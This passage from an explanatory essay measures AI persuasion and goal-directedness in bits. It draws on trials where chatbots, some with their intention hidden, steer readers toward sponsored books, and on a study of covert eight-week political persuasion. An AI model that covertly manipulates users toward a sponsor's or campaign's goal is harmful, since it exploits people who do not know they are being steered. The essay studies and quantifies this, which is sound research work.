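| Neutral | 26.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Persuading | 61.2% | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| Persuading, with labels | 55.5% | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| Persuading, intention hidden | 40.7% | 0.60 | 0.07 |

Allowing for chance differences between the groups, the 1.19 bits could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.4. The drop in sponsored picks when the books had labels is small enough to be due to chance.

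Choosing the sponsored books at random was clever, because books chosen by a publisher might have been more popular anyway. With random selection, someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time, whatever their taste.

Even a trial this clean has more than one reasonable baseline. The persuading chatbot gained 1.45 bits over the search page, where 22.4 per cent picked a sponsored book, and 1.61 bits over a random pick. Comparing it with the neutral chatbot isolates the effect of the instruction to persuade, while the search page is the better baseline for a shop that wants to know the effect of replacing its search page with such a chatbot.

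Participants' impressions would have been a poor substitute for a control group. Only 22 per cent of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, although it had more than doubled the share of sponsored picks. The bits measure how well the chatbot achieved the sponsor's goal, not harm to the reader. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people in all the groups kept the book about equally often. After Salvi and colleagues told them which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

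### Opinions, effort and energy

Political persuasion is harder to express in bits because researchers usually measure it on a scale instead of as a choice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Those who talked to a persuading AI moved about 13 points further towards the policy than people who had a neutral chat, and 4.6 points further than people who talked to elite competitive debaters. The 13-point figure is the better measure of the AI's effect if the alternative is no persuasion, but the 4.6-point figure is more relevant if a campaign would otherwise have hired debaters.

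In that experiment, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. In a follow-up study, when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. Longer replies take more computing, so energy use and influence probably rose together here.

Using more electricity doesn't always give an AI system a larger effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people were recruited to use a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much, although the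 eight weeks of chatting almost certainly used more electricity.

The choice of measure also affects this comparison. If opinions follow a bell curve that shifts without changing width, the relative entropy is proportional to the square of the shift. It is then 0.09 bits for the open conversation and 0.0008 bits for the covert campaign, a ratio of about 110, compared with 10 for the shifts themselves. The original shifts would be more informative for a campaign that needs to win votes.

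### Measuring goal-directedness from choices

A trial measures the effect on the people an AI tries to persuade, which depends partly on how easily they are persuaded. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, instead measures how consistently the AI itself pursues a goal, without using thermodynamics. The method takes a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function, and measures how well it predicts the AI's choices.

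In a simple case with n options, let u(a) be the expected utility of option a. An imperfect pursuer of the goal would choose a with a probability proportional to 2^(βu(a)), where β describes how reliably it picks the better options. The method finds the β that best fits the agent's choices and then calculates the average of

log₂ [predicted probability of the option chosen / (1/n)].

The baseline is a uniform random choice, so the measure doesn't require a control group. Suppose a chatbot repeatedly chooses which of two books to recommend, and the candidate goal is to promote the sponsored one. It scores 0.53 bits per choice if it recommends the sponsored book nine times in ten, and 1 bit if it always does. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, because β is fitted to the agent's behaviour and the best fit is then ten times smaller.

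The score doesn't measure influence, because the chatbot would get the same score if every reader ignored it. The score also depends on the list of candidate goals. If the sponsored book is always the cheaper one, a chatbot that tries to save readers money will score just as high for promoting the sponsor. Distinguishing the two goals would require tests in which the sponsored book costs more. For an agent that acts over many steps, the method also needs a model of what each action leads to, which is available for a small game but not for the open internet.

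### What an operator can measure now

A company that runs a chatbot can already measure several of these quantities:

- The power its servers use and the model's benchmark scores, which give watts per intelligence.
- The model's lift over another model, on tasks where a program can check the answers and the other model sometimes succeeds.
- An estimate of effective empowerment, from records of what an agent observed and did.
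- Goal-directedness, for choices among a few options with known consequences.
- The effect of a particular instruction or feature on users' choices, from a randomized trial.

Empowerment itself is much harder to calculate. For an agent with internet access, it would require working out the results of every sequence of actions the agent could take, including those it has never tried. Measuring learned structure requires an agreed description of everything there was to learn. Calculating Fagan's W requires the free energy of a world in which a passive object replaces the agent, which nobody can work out for a chatbot and its users.

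The most important baseline for a widely used AI, a society without it, may also be the hardest to get. A trial can withhold a persuasive instruction, or even the chatbot itself, from some users. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Those people also talk to one another, write articles and vote, so someone in a control group who never opens a chatbot still lives among people who do. The trial can therefore estimate the effect of one more user or one changed instruction, but there is no society without chatbots to compare with this one.
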